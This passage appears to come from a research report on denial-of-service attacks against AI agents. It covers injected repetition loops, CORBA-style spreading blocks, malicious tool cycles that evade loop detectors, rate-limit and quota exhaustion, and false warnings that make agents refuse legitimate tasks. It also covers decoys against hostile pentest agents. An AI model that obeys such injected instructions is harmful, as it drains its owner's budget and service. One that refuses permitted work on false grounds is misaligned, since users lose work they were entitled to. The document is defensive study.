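In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could make an agent repeat itself by telling it to. In 144 simulated tasks, they added to the user's request an instruction to repeat the previous action many times. The share of tasks that failed rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

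An attacker who can edit the user's request already has a lot of control. The researchers therefore also built two working agents, one for email and one for data files, and put the instruction in places other than the user's request. The table shows how often the instruction trapped the agent in a loop.

| Location of the instruction | Email agent | Data-file agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 90% | 85% |
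| Email or data file that the agent reads | 20% | 0% |
| Agent's stored memory | 0% | 0% |

The middle row applies to hostile web pages and messages, and its result is much less alarming. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a success rate of over 80% for loops caused by injected instructions. That figure appears to come from this study, in which case it applies only when the attacker controls the request. The study also counted failed tasks, not tokens, so it doesn't show what a loop would have cost.

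Repetition can spread between agents. In February 2025, Zhou, Li and colleagues tested an attack (*CORBA*, 2025) in which one agent receives an instruction that it keeps repeating to itself and passes on to every agent it can reach. An agent counts as blocked once it produces nothing but this repetition. In groups of ten agents running GPT-4o-mini, the attack blocked 79% of agents in one framework and 92% in another. A simpler instruction to repeat an action and tell others to do the same blocked 52% and 64% in the same two frameworks.

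CORBA did not outperform the simpler instruction on every model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it blocked 30% and 36% of the ten agents, slightly fewer than the simpler instruction did. The attack blocked more agents when one central agent was linked to all the others (92 to 98%) than when the agents were connected randomly (67 to 75%). Each figure is an average of only ten trials, and again the researchers did not measure cost.

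Both studies used models that are now old. *Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, tested agents in a live setting with email, Discord and a file system. The agents still got into conversations that wasted resources, and they readily started background processes with no stopping condition, even when the request was harmless. A limit on the agent's turns wouldn't stop these processes, since the agent can finish in a few turns and leave them running.

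### Cycles made of ordinary-looking tools

Lee and colleagues recorded very large token counts from agents whose sessions were limited to 1,000 turns, with chains of up to 20 tool calls per turn. Those limits appear to allow 20,000 calls per session. The malicious tools contained almost no logic. In one group, each tool's result directed the agent to the next stage of a review, and the last stage sent it back to the first, so each call was a reasonable response to the previous one.

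Lee and colleagues also tested the malicious tools on a simpler general-purpose agent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, token use rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10.8 for most models while accuracy hardly changed, so an owner who checked only the answers would not notice the attack. On a set of programming tasks, adding 100 ordinary tools to the 14 malicious ones raised GLM-4.7's token use from 7.6 to 14.6 times its normal level. The researchers suspect that calls to ordinary tools between the malicious ones made the cycle less regular and harder for the model to recognize.

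When the model's second-guessing was suppressed, the factor for GLM-4.7 on the same programming tasks was still 13.4, because the extra usage came from the number of calls rather than from long reasoning in any one call.

Software that looks for exact repetition might not help either. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call with the same arguments and result as an earlier one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that compares each call with the 20 most recent ones and asks the user to step in if the repetition continues after a warning. The developers added it because counting steps was too coarse to catch an agent that kept trying to read a nonexistent file. But one of Lee and colleagues' tools requires a higher number on each call, so no two calls are identical, and presumably neither approach would catch the loop.

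The attack requires the victim to install three malicious tool servers, which is a demanding condition. Some of the looping may also happen without an attacker. On harder programming problems, models sometimes entered long loops even when all the tools were benign, and the experiment excluded those problems.

### Accidental overruns

Bug reports are better evidence of what loops cost in practice. Khan used the public issue trackers of 21 projects to collect 63 reports of agents that exceeded their budgets between 2023 and April 2026. These were software failures with no attacker involved. The wider collection of 110 reports also includes requests for missing budget controls. Retry loops were the largest group in that collection, although two people sorting the reports by cause agreed only moderately.

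Two of the reports concern Claude Code and trace the overspending to a loop in the step that compresses the history to keep it from growing too long. One user spent $235 in four days.

The largest loss was about $2,150, which was most of the total in the catalogue, so the typical documented loss was small. Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, so he claims only that the problem recurs, not that it is common. Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of the report, but by then at least one user had lost money.

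In May 2026, an agent ran up a $6,531 Amazon bill while trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise internet routing. The episode began as a mistake, but people then interfered with the agent deliberately. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a first-hand account by a network engineer, has sections on "gaslighting" the agent and on wasting its outbound Amazon traffic, which Amazon charges for. It is unclear how much of the bill the interference added.

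Much of the money apparently went to cloud servers, not model calls. A token cap would not have limited the server charges, which continue even while the agent is idle. Cloud billing alerts run roughly a day behind actual spending (InfoQ, 2026), so an owner who relies on them may lose a day's money before the first warning.

### From accident to attack

None of these studies measured how often a hostile input could trigger the same failures. The accident reports show that loops occur without an attacker, and the code survey shows where they could occur, but neither shows that an outsider can start one at will.

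A simple model suggests why the rarity of accidents is little comfort. Suppose a program repeats a model call until the output passes a check, and each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others. The average number of calls is then

1 / (1 − q)

If 5% of attempts fail, the program makes 1.05 calls on average, and three failures in a row happen about once in 8,000 tasks. The developer may never see a long loop in testing. If a hostile document raises the failure rate to 99%, the same program averages 100 calls. (Real attempts aren't independent. An input that fails once is likely to fail again, so long loops should be more common than the model predicts even without an attacker.)

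The hard part for the attacker is raising q. Someone who runs a tool server can do this easily by returning an error every time, so the 28 loops in which a tool's behaviour can trigger a retry look the most exposed. Even in those loops, the agent has to use the attacker's tool, and where the model decides whether to retry, it must keep deciding to do so. Raising q is harder for the author of a web page, because the page must influence the model's output on every turn. The only direct measurement here is the 2024 test with email and data files, where the success rates were 20% and 0%.

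The evidence that hostile tools can sustain loops is stronger. Lee and colleagues sustained cycles in recent models, and in the *OverServe* experiments a truthful status report was enough to keep agents checking until they reached their turn limit. If an agent with one of the 68 confirmed loops used such a tool, no turn limit would stop it. This combination is plausible, but Hou and colleagues did not test it.

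## Rate limits and quotas as targets

If nothing in an agent's own code stops a loop, the model provider's rate limit will at least slow it down. But the owner's other agents usually share that limit, so an attacker who makes a few agents wasteful can slow down all of them.

### How a rate limit works

Many services use a rule called a token bucket. (These "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text.) The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at a rate of r permits per second. Each request takes permits out, and the service refuses a request if too few are left. In t seconds, a customer can use at most

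b + r·t

permits. If b is 10 and r is 1, an agent can send ten requests at once but then only one per second, or 70 in the first minute. An agent that uses d permits per second, where d is greater than r, empties a full bucket in b / (d − r) seconds.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, all enforced with token buckets. A limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request per second, so a short burst can exceed it. The service rejects requests over the limit with error 429, "too many requests", and usually states how many seconds to wait.

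| Limit | Size | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest standard tier | 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute | The whole organization |
| Anthropic's monthly spending cap, same tier | $500 | The whole organization |
| GitHub requests by a logged-in user | 5,000 an hour | The user's access tokens and the apps acting for that user |

OpenAI also sets limits per day, and some of its models share a single limit.

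GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* permits up to 900 simple read requests a minute to one part of the service, and at that speed an agent would use up the hourly allowance in under six minutes. The developer's other tools would then have to wait for the rest of the hour. In the *OverServe* experiments, one attacked agent made about 2,720 API requests in a task, so two such tasks would use up the hourly allowance.

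An agent that empties a token bucket can often resume within a minute, but one that uses up a weekly quota on the first day may be unable to work for the other six days. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, the service refuses all requests until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. It returns the same 429 error as for a short-term rate limit but gives no waiting time, and the host's retries will fail while the cap is in force.

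### Fifty agents on one account

Suppose a company runs 50 agents on one account, and each uses 30,000 input tokens a minute. Together they use 1.5 million of the 2 million tokens the provider allows. If hostile documents make five of the agents use five times as much, those five use 750,000 tokens and the other 45 still use 1.35 million, for a total of 2.1 million. Because the limit applies to the whole organization, the provider throttles all 50.

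The table shows how the damage grows. It assumes that the bucket is full at the start and holds one minute's allowance.

| Increase in the five agents' use | Total demand per minute | Time until refusals start | Share of demand within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.95 million | Never | 100% |
| 5 times | 2.1 million | 20 minutes | 95% |
| 10 times | 2.85 million | 2.4 minutes | 70% |
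| 20 times | 4.35 million | 51 seconds | 46% |

With a fivefold increase, the provider still accepts 95% of the demand. But an agent needs many calls to finish a task, so if refusals were random and the hosts never retried, only about 38% of 20-call tasks would finish.

A sudden increase in use can also cause refusals below the stated limit, because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict how fast a customer's use can grow. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers using at least a million input tokens a minute should increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The tenfold attack would raise total demand by 90% at once.

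Providers also differ in how they count cached text toward rate limits. OpenAI counts it in full, but Anthropic does not count text read from the cache toward its input limits. A hostile tool result that stays in an agent's cached history therefore counts toward Anthropic's input limit only when the host first stores it. An attacker could instead target the output limit, which for Opus 5.5 is only a fifth of the input limit, for instance with a decoy problem that makes the model reason longer.

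### Retries that prolong an overload

Hosts need retries to recover from occasional refused requests, but immediate retries can make an overload outlast its cause. OpenAI counts failed requests toward its per-minute limits. If 50 agents each retried refused requests twice a second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute, which could keep them over a limit of 4,000 even after the hostile documents were gone.

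A similar feedback loop can overload the service itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend unanswered requests every four steps. The server catches up after a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog keeps growing even though new requests have returned to their normal rate.

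Once more than 20 overdue requests are waiting, their retries add more than five messages per step to the 30 new requests, so messages arrive faster than the server can process them. The server also wastes capacity on retries of requests it has already answered.

Systems researchers call this a metastable failure, a failure that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the framework and, in a passage quoted by Brooker (2021), treats the feedback loop as the root cause because many different triggers can start it. Blocking one hostile page therefore does not fix an agent host that retries too aggressively.

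In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, mostly by searching public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Where the duration was known, the outages mostly lasted between about an hour and three days, and engineers often had to drop or throttle requests to recover. The usual triggers were engineering mistakes and traffic surges, so these cases don't show that attackers cause such failures. Metastable failures are also rare. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, reports that existing safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures in the public cloud.

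The standard remedy is to wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and to add a random delay. Without the random delay, agents refused at the same moment would all retry at the same moment. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, growing delays eliminated the failure. Processing new requests before retries also eliminated it, without the extra waiting, but only the service's operator can make that change.

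Limiting attempts per request is not enough, because the server might still receive 90 messages per step if each of the 30 new requests led to three attempts. A retry budget instead limits retries across all requests. If retries are capped at 10% of new requests, the server receives at most 33 messages per step, within its capacity of 35.

Retries can also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. If the provider's software library makes three attempts, the host calls the library three times, and the model attempts the failing tool call three times, one action can produce 27 requests. OpenAI advises developers to disable the library's retries or count them toward the application's own limits, and to cap the total time spent retrying.

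A circuit breaker goes further and suspends calls to a service after a set number of failures. The host later sends a single test call and resumes normal use if it succeeds. The pause gives the service time to recover and saves the operator from paying for work the agents cannot finish. But an attacker might be able to trip a breaker that many agents share, for instance by getting one agent to send repeated invalid requests. The breaker should therefore count errors that indicate an overload and ignore those caused by a faulty request.

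### Caps that cause outages

When an attacker runs up an agent's bill, a spending cap limits the charges but can also cause an outage. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have the same problem. The lock stops an attacker from guessing the password, but anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

The most expensive attacked Claude request in *Clawdrain* cost $1.01. About 500 requests at that price would reach the $500 monthly cap in Anthropic's lowest standard tier. An attacker who triggered that many on the first of the month could put the agent out of service for weeks.

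Shorter quota periods reduce the damage. Suppose a company normally spends $10 a day on its agents, and an attack adds $90 a day. A $500 monthly cap runs out after five days. With a cap of $16 a day, the agents would run for just under four hours each day of the attack and return to normal the day after it ended. But the daily cap also stops the agents on days without an attack if legitimate work costs more than 60% above the usual amount.

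Stopping the agent completely makes the most sense when the work can wait. An overnight research task can restart the next day, after someone has found out what went wrong. Until then, the owner doesn't know whether further spending will produce anything useful. Stopping also makes the problem visible, whereas it may go unnoticed for weeks if the agent keeps running on a cheaper model.

For an assistant that handles customers' orders, an outage may cost more than the wasted tokens. The owner could keep a reduced service running by switching to a cheaper model, turning off web access, or passing urgent requests to staff. Reserving part of the budget for trusted requests would help too.

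A fallback only works if it doesn't depend on the exhausted limit. Most current Claude models have their own rate limits, so a throttled agent can switch to another model. At OpenAI, the two models may share a limit. Switching models does not help once the organization has reached its monthly cap, so the host has to switch before then.

The fallback also needs the same safety checks as the normal service, or an attacker could exhaust the normal service to reach a less protected one. Guardrail services can be overloaded too. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a guardrail has a hard budget, the system must either let actions through unchecked or deny service when that budget runs out.

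### Content that makes an agent refuse

An attacker can also stop an agent without exhausting a rate limit or quota, by causing the agent or its provider's safety filter to refuse a legitimate task. The refusal may cost less than completing the task, so a monitor for high spending will not detect the attack.

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed false compliance warnings in material that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks. The table shows how often an agent completed a task without the warning but failed with it.

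| Model | Normal instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini was the hardest model to stop under normal instructions but the easiest when told to be cautious. It succeeded on 96% of the tasks without a warning under either instruction, so an owner who tested only those tasks would have missed the problem. Xiao ran each task only once per condition, and GPT-5.4 failed 12% of the tasks even without a warning, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

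Checking warnings against official records let agents complete many of the tasks that false warnings had stopped. On 15 document tasks, the cautious agents completed 13 to 33% of the tasks containing a false warning, depending on the model. When told to verify warnings before stopping, they completed 73 to 100%. On a set of publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31 to 38%. The experiment supplied correct labels showing which sources were trustworthy, whereas a real host would have to determine this itself.

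Safety filters that run outside the model can fail in a similar way. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made the filter Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests. The attack is hard to carry out because it requires access to the filter's internals and a way to insert text into the victim's requests.

Attackers have already tried a simpler version in malware. Security teams use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors add text likely to make the model refuse before it finishes the analysis. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave one such file to several models. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setting, and Gemini's blocked it through the developer interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model completed it. A test of one file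 is weak evidence of how often this works, and providers may have changed their filters since.

The security company ESET found the same technique in a script used against a target in Ukraine. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. Some samples are meant to persuade the model that the file is safe, so that figure is not a refusal rate.

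Tests of agent security can miss these attacks if they count every refusal as a successful defence. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, distinguishes an agent that rejects a hostile instruction and finishes its work from one that stops because of a false restriction. Malware scanners need to make the same distinction. Cohen and ESET both recommend further checks when the model gives no answer, because a scanner that treats this as "nothing found" would let the file through.

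A safety filter can block urgent work even when no attacker is trying to trigger it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial providers' filters blocked the company's staff from analysing logs of an attack on its systems because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running on the company's own machines.

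## Accounts and standing on third-party platforms

An agent that exceeds a rate limit can usually resume once the limit resets, but the platform may treat the episode as abuse. GitHub warns that it may ban a program that keeps sending requests while rate limited. Such a ban could last long after the attack ends.

### How a hostile page can cost a user their account

Suppose the developer's agent is logged in to the code-hosting site and reads a page claiming that everyone affected by the broken library must be warned. The agent posts the same comment in 60 discussions. Readers report the comments as spam, and that night the site's automated system suspends the developer's account.

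At the prices assumed earlier, the input for 60 model calls with a 2,000-token starting prompt and 200-token tool results would cost about $1.40. The developer also loses access to private code and can't publish a fix for their own software, which could cost far more.

The site can't easily tell that the developer is a victim, because the comments came from the developer's account with a valid login, and the hostile page that prompted them may be on another site. A rate limit may not stop the comments. GitHub generally allows up to 500 posts and similar actions an hour, so 60 identical comments could stay within that limit and still count as spam.

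An agent can also break some platform rules with a single action, such as solving a CAPTCHA. But the attacker can't be sure of the outcome, because platforms rarely publish the thresholds at which they suspend accounts, and the agent might ignore the page.

### Fake clicks and forged mail

Attackers have used this method against website owners who run ads. Google's AdSense pays owners when visitors click on the ads, and it can suspend owners whose ads attract fake clicks. A rival can send fake clicks to get an owner suspended.

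In February 2020, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that extortionists were threatening to trigger Google's abuse system against publishers unless the publishers paid $5,000 in bitcoin. Google replied that such sabotage was extremely rare and that it had safeguards in place. The threat still shows that criminals saw a platform's abuse system as a way to attack its customers.

Forged email is an older example. In 1997, a user who had lost an account at the web host joes.com for spamming took revenge by sending spam that appeared to come from the host's owner, Joe Doll. Angry recipients attacked the site and knocked it offline. People now call this kind of forgery a "joe job", and it can also lead mail providers to block the domain named in the forged messages.

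Mail providers have since made forgery harder. A domain's owner can publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail and add a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server can then reject a forgery without penalizing the real domain.

These checks don't help when a hostile document causes an agent to send spam from its owner's real account, because the messages are authentic. Google tells senders to keep spam complaints from Gmail users below 0.3%. A company that sends 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users would reach that level with 15 complaints, and 200 unwanted messages from an agent could plausibly provoke that many. If a bulk sender exceeds the threshold, Google won't help it with delivery problems until its complaint rate has stayed below 0.3% for a week, so the damage would continue after the attack ended.

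### Suspensions of agent users so far

There appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately getting an agent's owner suspended, and none of the experiments described above tested such an attack. In the DN42 episode, strangers interfered with a live agent, but the reported loss was its owner's Amazon bill.

Platforms have suspended agent users for other reasons. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside coding tools from using its flat-rate Claude subscriptions. The company's automated abuse filters had banned some users of those tools, and it said it was reversing the mistaken bans. The next month, Google restricted subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to its Antigravity coding service. Some of them said they hadn't known this broke the rules.

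In both cases, customers had chosen the software themselves. The cases show that automated systems suspend paying agent users, sometimes by mistake, but it remains unknown how easily an outsider could cause a suspension.

### What the platforms' rules allow

Large platforms differ widely in how much automation they accept. Where they allow it, they usually want it to go through their official API.

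| Platform | Automated access | What can lead to a suspension | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Allowed through the API | Excessive requests, bulk posting, spam | Appeal form |
| LinkedIn | Banned without permission | Bots that send messages, add contacts or copy profiles | Request for review, sometimes with an identity check |
| X | Allowed through the API | Scripts that operate the website, unsolicited bulk replies | Appeal form |
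| eBay | Banned without permission | Any breach of the user agreement | Customer service, then usually arbitration for US users |
| Amazon's store | Allowed if the agent identifies itself | Any breach, or Amazon's own decision | Customer service, then arbitration or small claims court |

In February 2026, eBay expanded its list of banned automation to include AI agents that place orders without human review. An agent can break LinkedIn's rules by sending one polite message through the website, but GitHub would probably accept the same agent until it became a nuisance.

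GitHub, LinkedIn, X and Amazon hold account owners responsible for what happens through their accounts. LinkedIn makes an exception for misuse that the member has reported. That could help the victim of a hostile page, though LinkedIn might respond that the member broke the rules by using an agent at all.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) contain the most detailed rules for agents. An agent must give its name in every web request, answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and stop using the store if Amazon asks. It may not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

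Even an agent that follows these rules may put the customer's account at risk. Under another part of the same document, a customer's licence to use the store doesn't cover collecting product listings or prices, which a shopping agent does when it compares offers. Amazon can also close an account "in its sole discretion", and the document sets out no procedure for appealing the closure.

Since August 2026, Amazon customers who dispute a decision have had to contact customer service, then submit a formal notice and negotiate for 60 days before a private arbitrator can hear the case, as PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) explains. Disputes that qualify can still go to small claims court. If 25 or more customers with coordinated lawyers file similar claims within six months, the arbitrators handle the claims in batches.

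Amazon pays most of the cost of arbitration, but a suspended customer could easily wait two months before the case starts. A ruling for one customer sets no precedent for others, so each victim of the same hostile page might have to prove separately that their agent was misled.

Amazon's sellers have more to lose, since a suspension can stop their income. Similar requirements, which Amazon announced in a notice to sellers, took effect in March 2026 for any agent a seller uses. A hostile message that misled a seller's pricing or customer service agent could therefore endanger the whole business.

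### Suspension by the model provider

A model provider can stop all of a company's agents at once by suspending the company's account. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage policies, which prohibit, for example, attempts to build weapons or break into computer systems. Both providers accept appeals.

A hostile document could fill an agent's context with text that resembles such an attempt. The provider's filters might then count the requests against the owner, who may never have seen the text. In the earlier cases of blocked malware analysis, filters reacted to the material being analyzed, but the provider refused the work and did not suspend the account. It's unclear how often repeated refusals lead to a suspension.

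Companies that run agents for many customers can give OpenAI an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the rest of the organization. The identifier helps less when the same hostile page reaches many users, because the violations appear to come from all of them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court case on agents that act through a user's account concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the assistant's activity after repeated requests to stop, and of putting customers' private data at risk. Amazon sued four days later.

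In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' accounts. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August.

The main issue was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

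*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court was concerned Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

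That footnote matters most for an agent's owner, because if the customer is the one accessing the site, a platform can more easily argue that the customer also broke the rules when a hostile page misled the agent. Below McCarthy's article, the blog's publisher, Eric Goldman, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could sue them instead, which the court did not decide.

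The decision may not protect agents that work differently from Comet. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the decision depends on Comet's design. If an agent ran in its maker's data centre and contacted Amazon from there, Amazon would have a stronger argument that the maker is accessing the store.

Amazon then asked all the Ninth Circuit's judges to reconsider the ruling, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

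The case has returned to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon could also weaken the basis of the August ruling if it shows that Comet works differently from what the judges were told.

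Amazon had blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon didn't need a court order to block Muse, so winning in court does not guarantee an agent access to the store.

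### Strict enforcement and its victims

Platforms have good reasons to act quickly and automatically. A hijacked agent can send hundreds of messages before an employee has read the first complaint, and those messages harm recipients whether or not the agent's owner meant any harm. If a platform routinely accepted "my agent was tricked" as an excuse, spammers would soon use it too. Publishing the exact thresholds would help attackers avoid them just as much as legitimate users.

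Automatic enforcement also makes many mistakes when abuse is rare. Suppose one million accounts use agents on a platform in a given week, and hostile pages trick the agents on 1,000 of those accounts into abusing the platform. A detector that catches 95% of these accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would suspend 950 abusive accounts and 4,995 harmless ones. About five in six suspensions would be mistakes, and the rest would fall on owners whose agents had been tricked.

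Users also have reason to doubt that platforms' rules are only about abuse. PPC Land reports that Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never display the ads. Amazon told the press that agents also bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. A rule against undeclared agents can protect both customers and this income, so Amazon's financial interest alone doesn't discredit the rule.

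In a brief supporting Perplexity, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organizations argued more broadly that providing a tool isn't unlawful access in itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also supported Perplexity, telling the court that journalists and researchers study platforms with tools that also work through users' accounts. Both briefs were about hacking law, so they don't show that a platform should have to keep a user's account open while the user's agent is sending spam.

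As a reasonable compromise, a platform could stop the harmful activity immediately but delay lasting penalties. It could block the account from posting, or cancel only the agent's access, while still letting the owner log in and retrieve their files. This would protect other users almost as well as a full suspension, and it would make the attack less worthwhile because the victim would lose a few days of posting instead of the account.

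### Protecting an account

Owners can limit what an agent does on each platform. An owner might allow 200 page views a day on a code-hosting site but only five comments, and require a person's approval before the agent posts the same text twice. The limit has to cover the whole account, because 20 agents sharing it could otherwise post 100 comments a day. Where a platform bans automated posting, even one comment can break the rules, so approval matters more than the number of comments.

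A separate account for the agent can protect the owner's main account. GitHub allows a person to have a machine account for automated work, and the owner can limit its access to a few projects. If GitHub suspends the machine account, the owner may still be able to work from the main one. LinkedIn allows only one account per person, so a second one would break its rules. Platforms can link accounts that share a payment card or computer and suspend them together.

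Better identification would help platforms tell well-behaved agents from disguised ones. Amazon asks agents to put a name in each request, but any program can copy that name. A fake agent could misbehave under a real agent's name and get the real agent blocked, much like the spammer who forged Joe Doll's address.

Web Bot Auth, a standard promoted by the internet company Cloudflare, replaces the name with a digital signature. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the receiving site uses the public key to check the signature. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

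The signature shows who operates the agent but not whether a hostile page has misled it. If the platform counts abuse against the operator's key, a few misled agents could harm the reputation of every customer who shares that key. Signing also makes agents easier to block, so operators have little reason to adopt it unless platforms treat signed agents better, such as by warning them before suspension.

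A log of the agent's actions gives the owner evidence for an appeal. It should record the time and account for each action, what the user had asked for, and the tool result the agent read just before. The host should store the log where the agent can't change it, and outside the platform, because a suspended owner may lose access to everything stored on it. The log can show that the owner didn't intend the abuse, but terms like Amazon's hold the owner responsible anyway, so the log supports a request for leniency more than a legal defence.

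In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives suspended users stronger rights. When a platform suspends an account because of what the user posted, it must explain the facts and the rule it relied on, and say whether it used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and may not decide complaints by software alone. A dissatisfied user can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding.

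These rights do not fully protect victims of attacks on agents. The duties concern information that users provide, such as posts and messages, so they may not apply to a suspension for sending too many requests. The duty to give reasons also excludes deceptive commercial content sent in large volumes. If an attacker makes an agent send large numbers of fake advertisements, the agent's owner could therefore have no right to an explanation.

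## Decoys that exhaust hostile agents

Defenders can plant false leads or endless pages to waste the time and money of an attacker who uses an AI agent to break into computers. These decoys cost little to make, but the agent has to make model calls to find out that they are worthless. Defenders can use them even when the attacker has no account that a platform could suspend, which is often the case.

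### False leads on a network

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested 15 techniques against penetration-testing agents, which look for weaknesses in computer systems and try to break in. Some techniques hide real targets, some lure the agent into revealing itself, and others trap it in useless work. A free tool called CHeaT plants misleading text where people rarely look, such as logs, configuration files and hidden comments in web pages.

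In one test, an agent called PentestGPT had access to a file server with 250 nested folders, all with enticing names. Over 20 trials, it consistently followed them to the bottom. A defender can create such folders in seconds. If an agent started with a 2,000-token prompt and kept a 100-token listing of each folder, it would use about 3.6 million input tokens to reach the bottom, which would cost about $11 at the $3 per million assumed earlier. In another test, a list of more than 2,000 files stayed in the agent's history and made every later step 60 times slower.

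The main experiment used 4,233 pieces of misleading text, three agents and four models. The text worked 55% of the time against GPT-4o and 68% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in between. An attempt counted as a success once the false information entered the agent's notes, so these rates don't measure how much effort the agent wasted.

The researchers then had PentestGPT, running GPT-4o, attack each of 11 practice machines three times with ten decoys and three times without. It found a way in on 19 of the 33 runs without decoys and on none of the runs with them, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report as a 100% success rate for the defence. On three of the machines, it never found a way in even without decoys, so the results from those three can't be used to judge the decoys.

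An attacker who knows about the decoys can tell the agent to distrust what it reads. This cut the success rate of the misleading text from 84% to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of harmless text, which would make it nearly useless. A majority vote among several detectors worked better, cutting the success rate to 14% while rejecting 25% of harmless text.

CHeaT did less well against other agents. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) tested it on three AI website vulnerability scanners. On one test site, CHeaT reduced the share of vulnerable pages that one scanner reached from 100% to 11%. On another site, the same scanner still reached 92% of vulnerable pages, and on a third, a different scanner reached more with CHeaT than without it.

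The WebMaze defence builds an imitation website and links to it from the real one. Across 12 web applications, decoys made up 93% of the different pages that the scanners requested. When WebMaze's developers told the scanners to avoid decoys, the share was still 86 to 95%, depending on the scanner and model. Each scanner had only 20 minutes or 100 rounds, so an attacker that runs for longer might get further.

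### Fake bugs in source code

Decoys on a live system can't distract an attacker who searches a program's source code on their own computer. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts decoys in the code itself.

An agent can suspect a bug after reading a few lines, but confirming it means tracing how data moves through the program and finding an input that triggers the bug. In 300 runs with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, checking a suspicion took about 11 times as long as forming one. In the average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions, started to check 24 of them and abandoned 63% of those checks, so any time it spent on a fake bug left less time for real ones.

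The researchers' system, RedHerring, copies the structure of real past vulnerabilities but puts the dangerous code behind a condition that no input can meet. In one version, the dangerous code runs only if an input x satisfies

x² mod N = A

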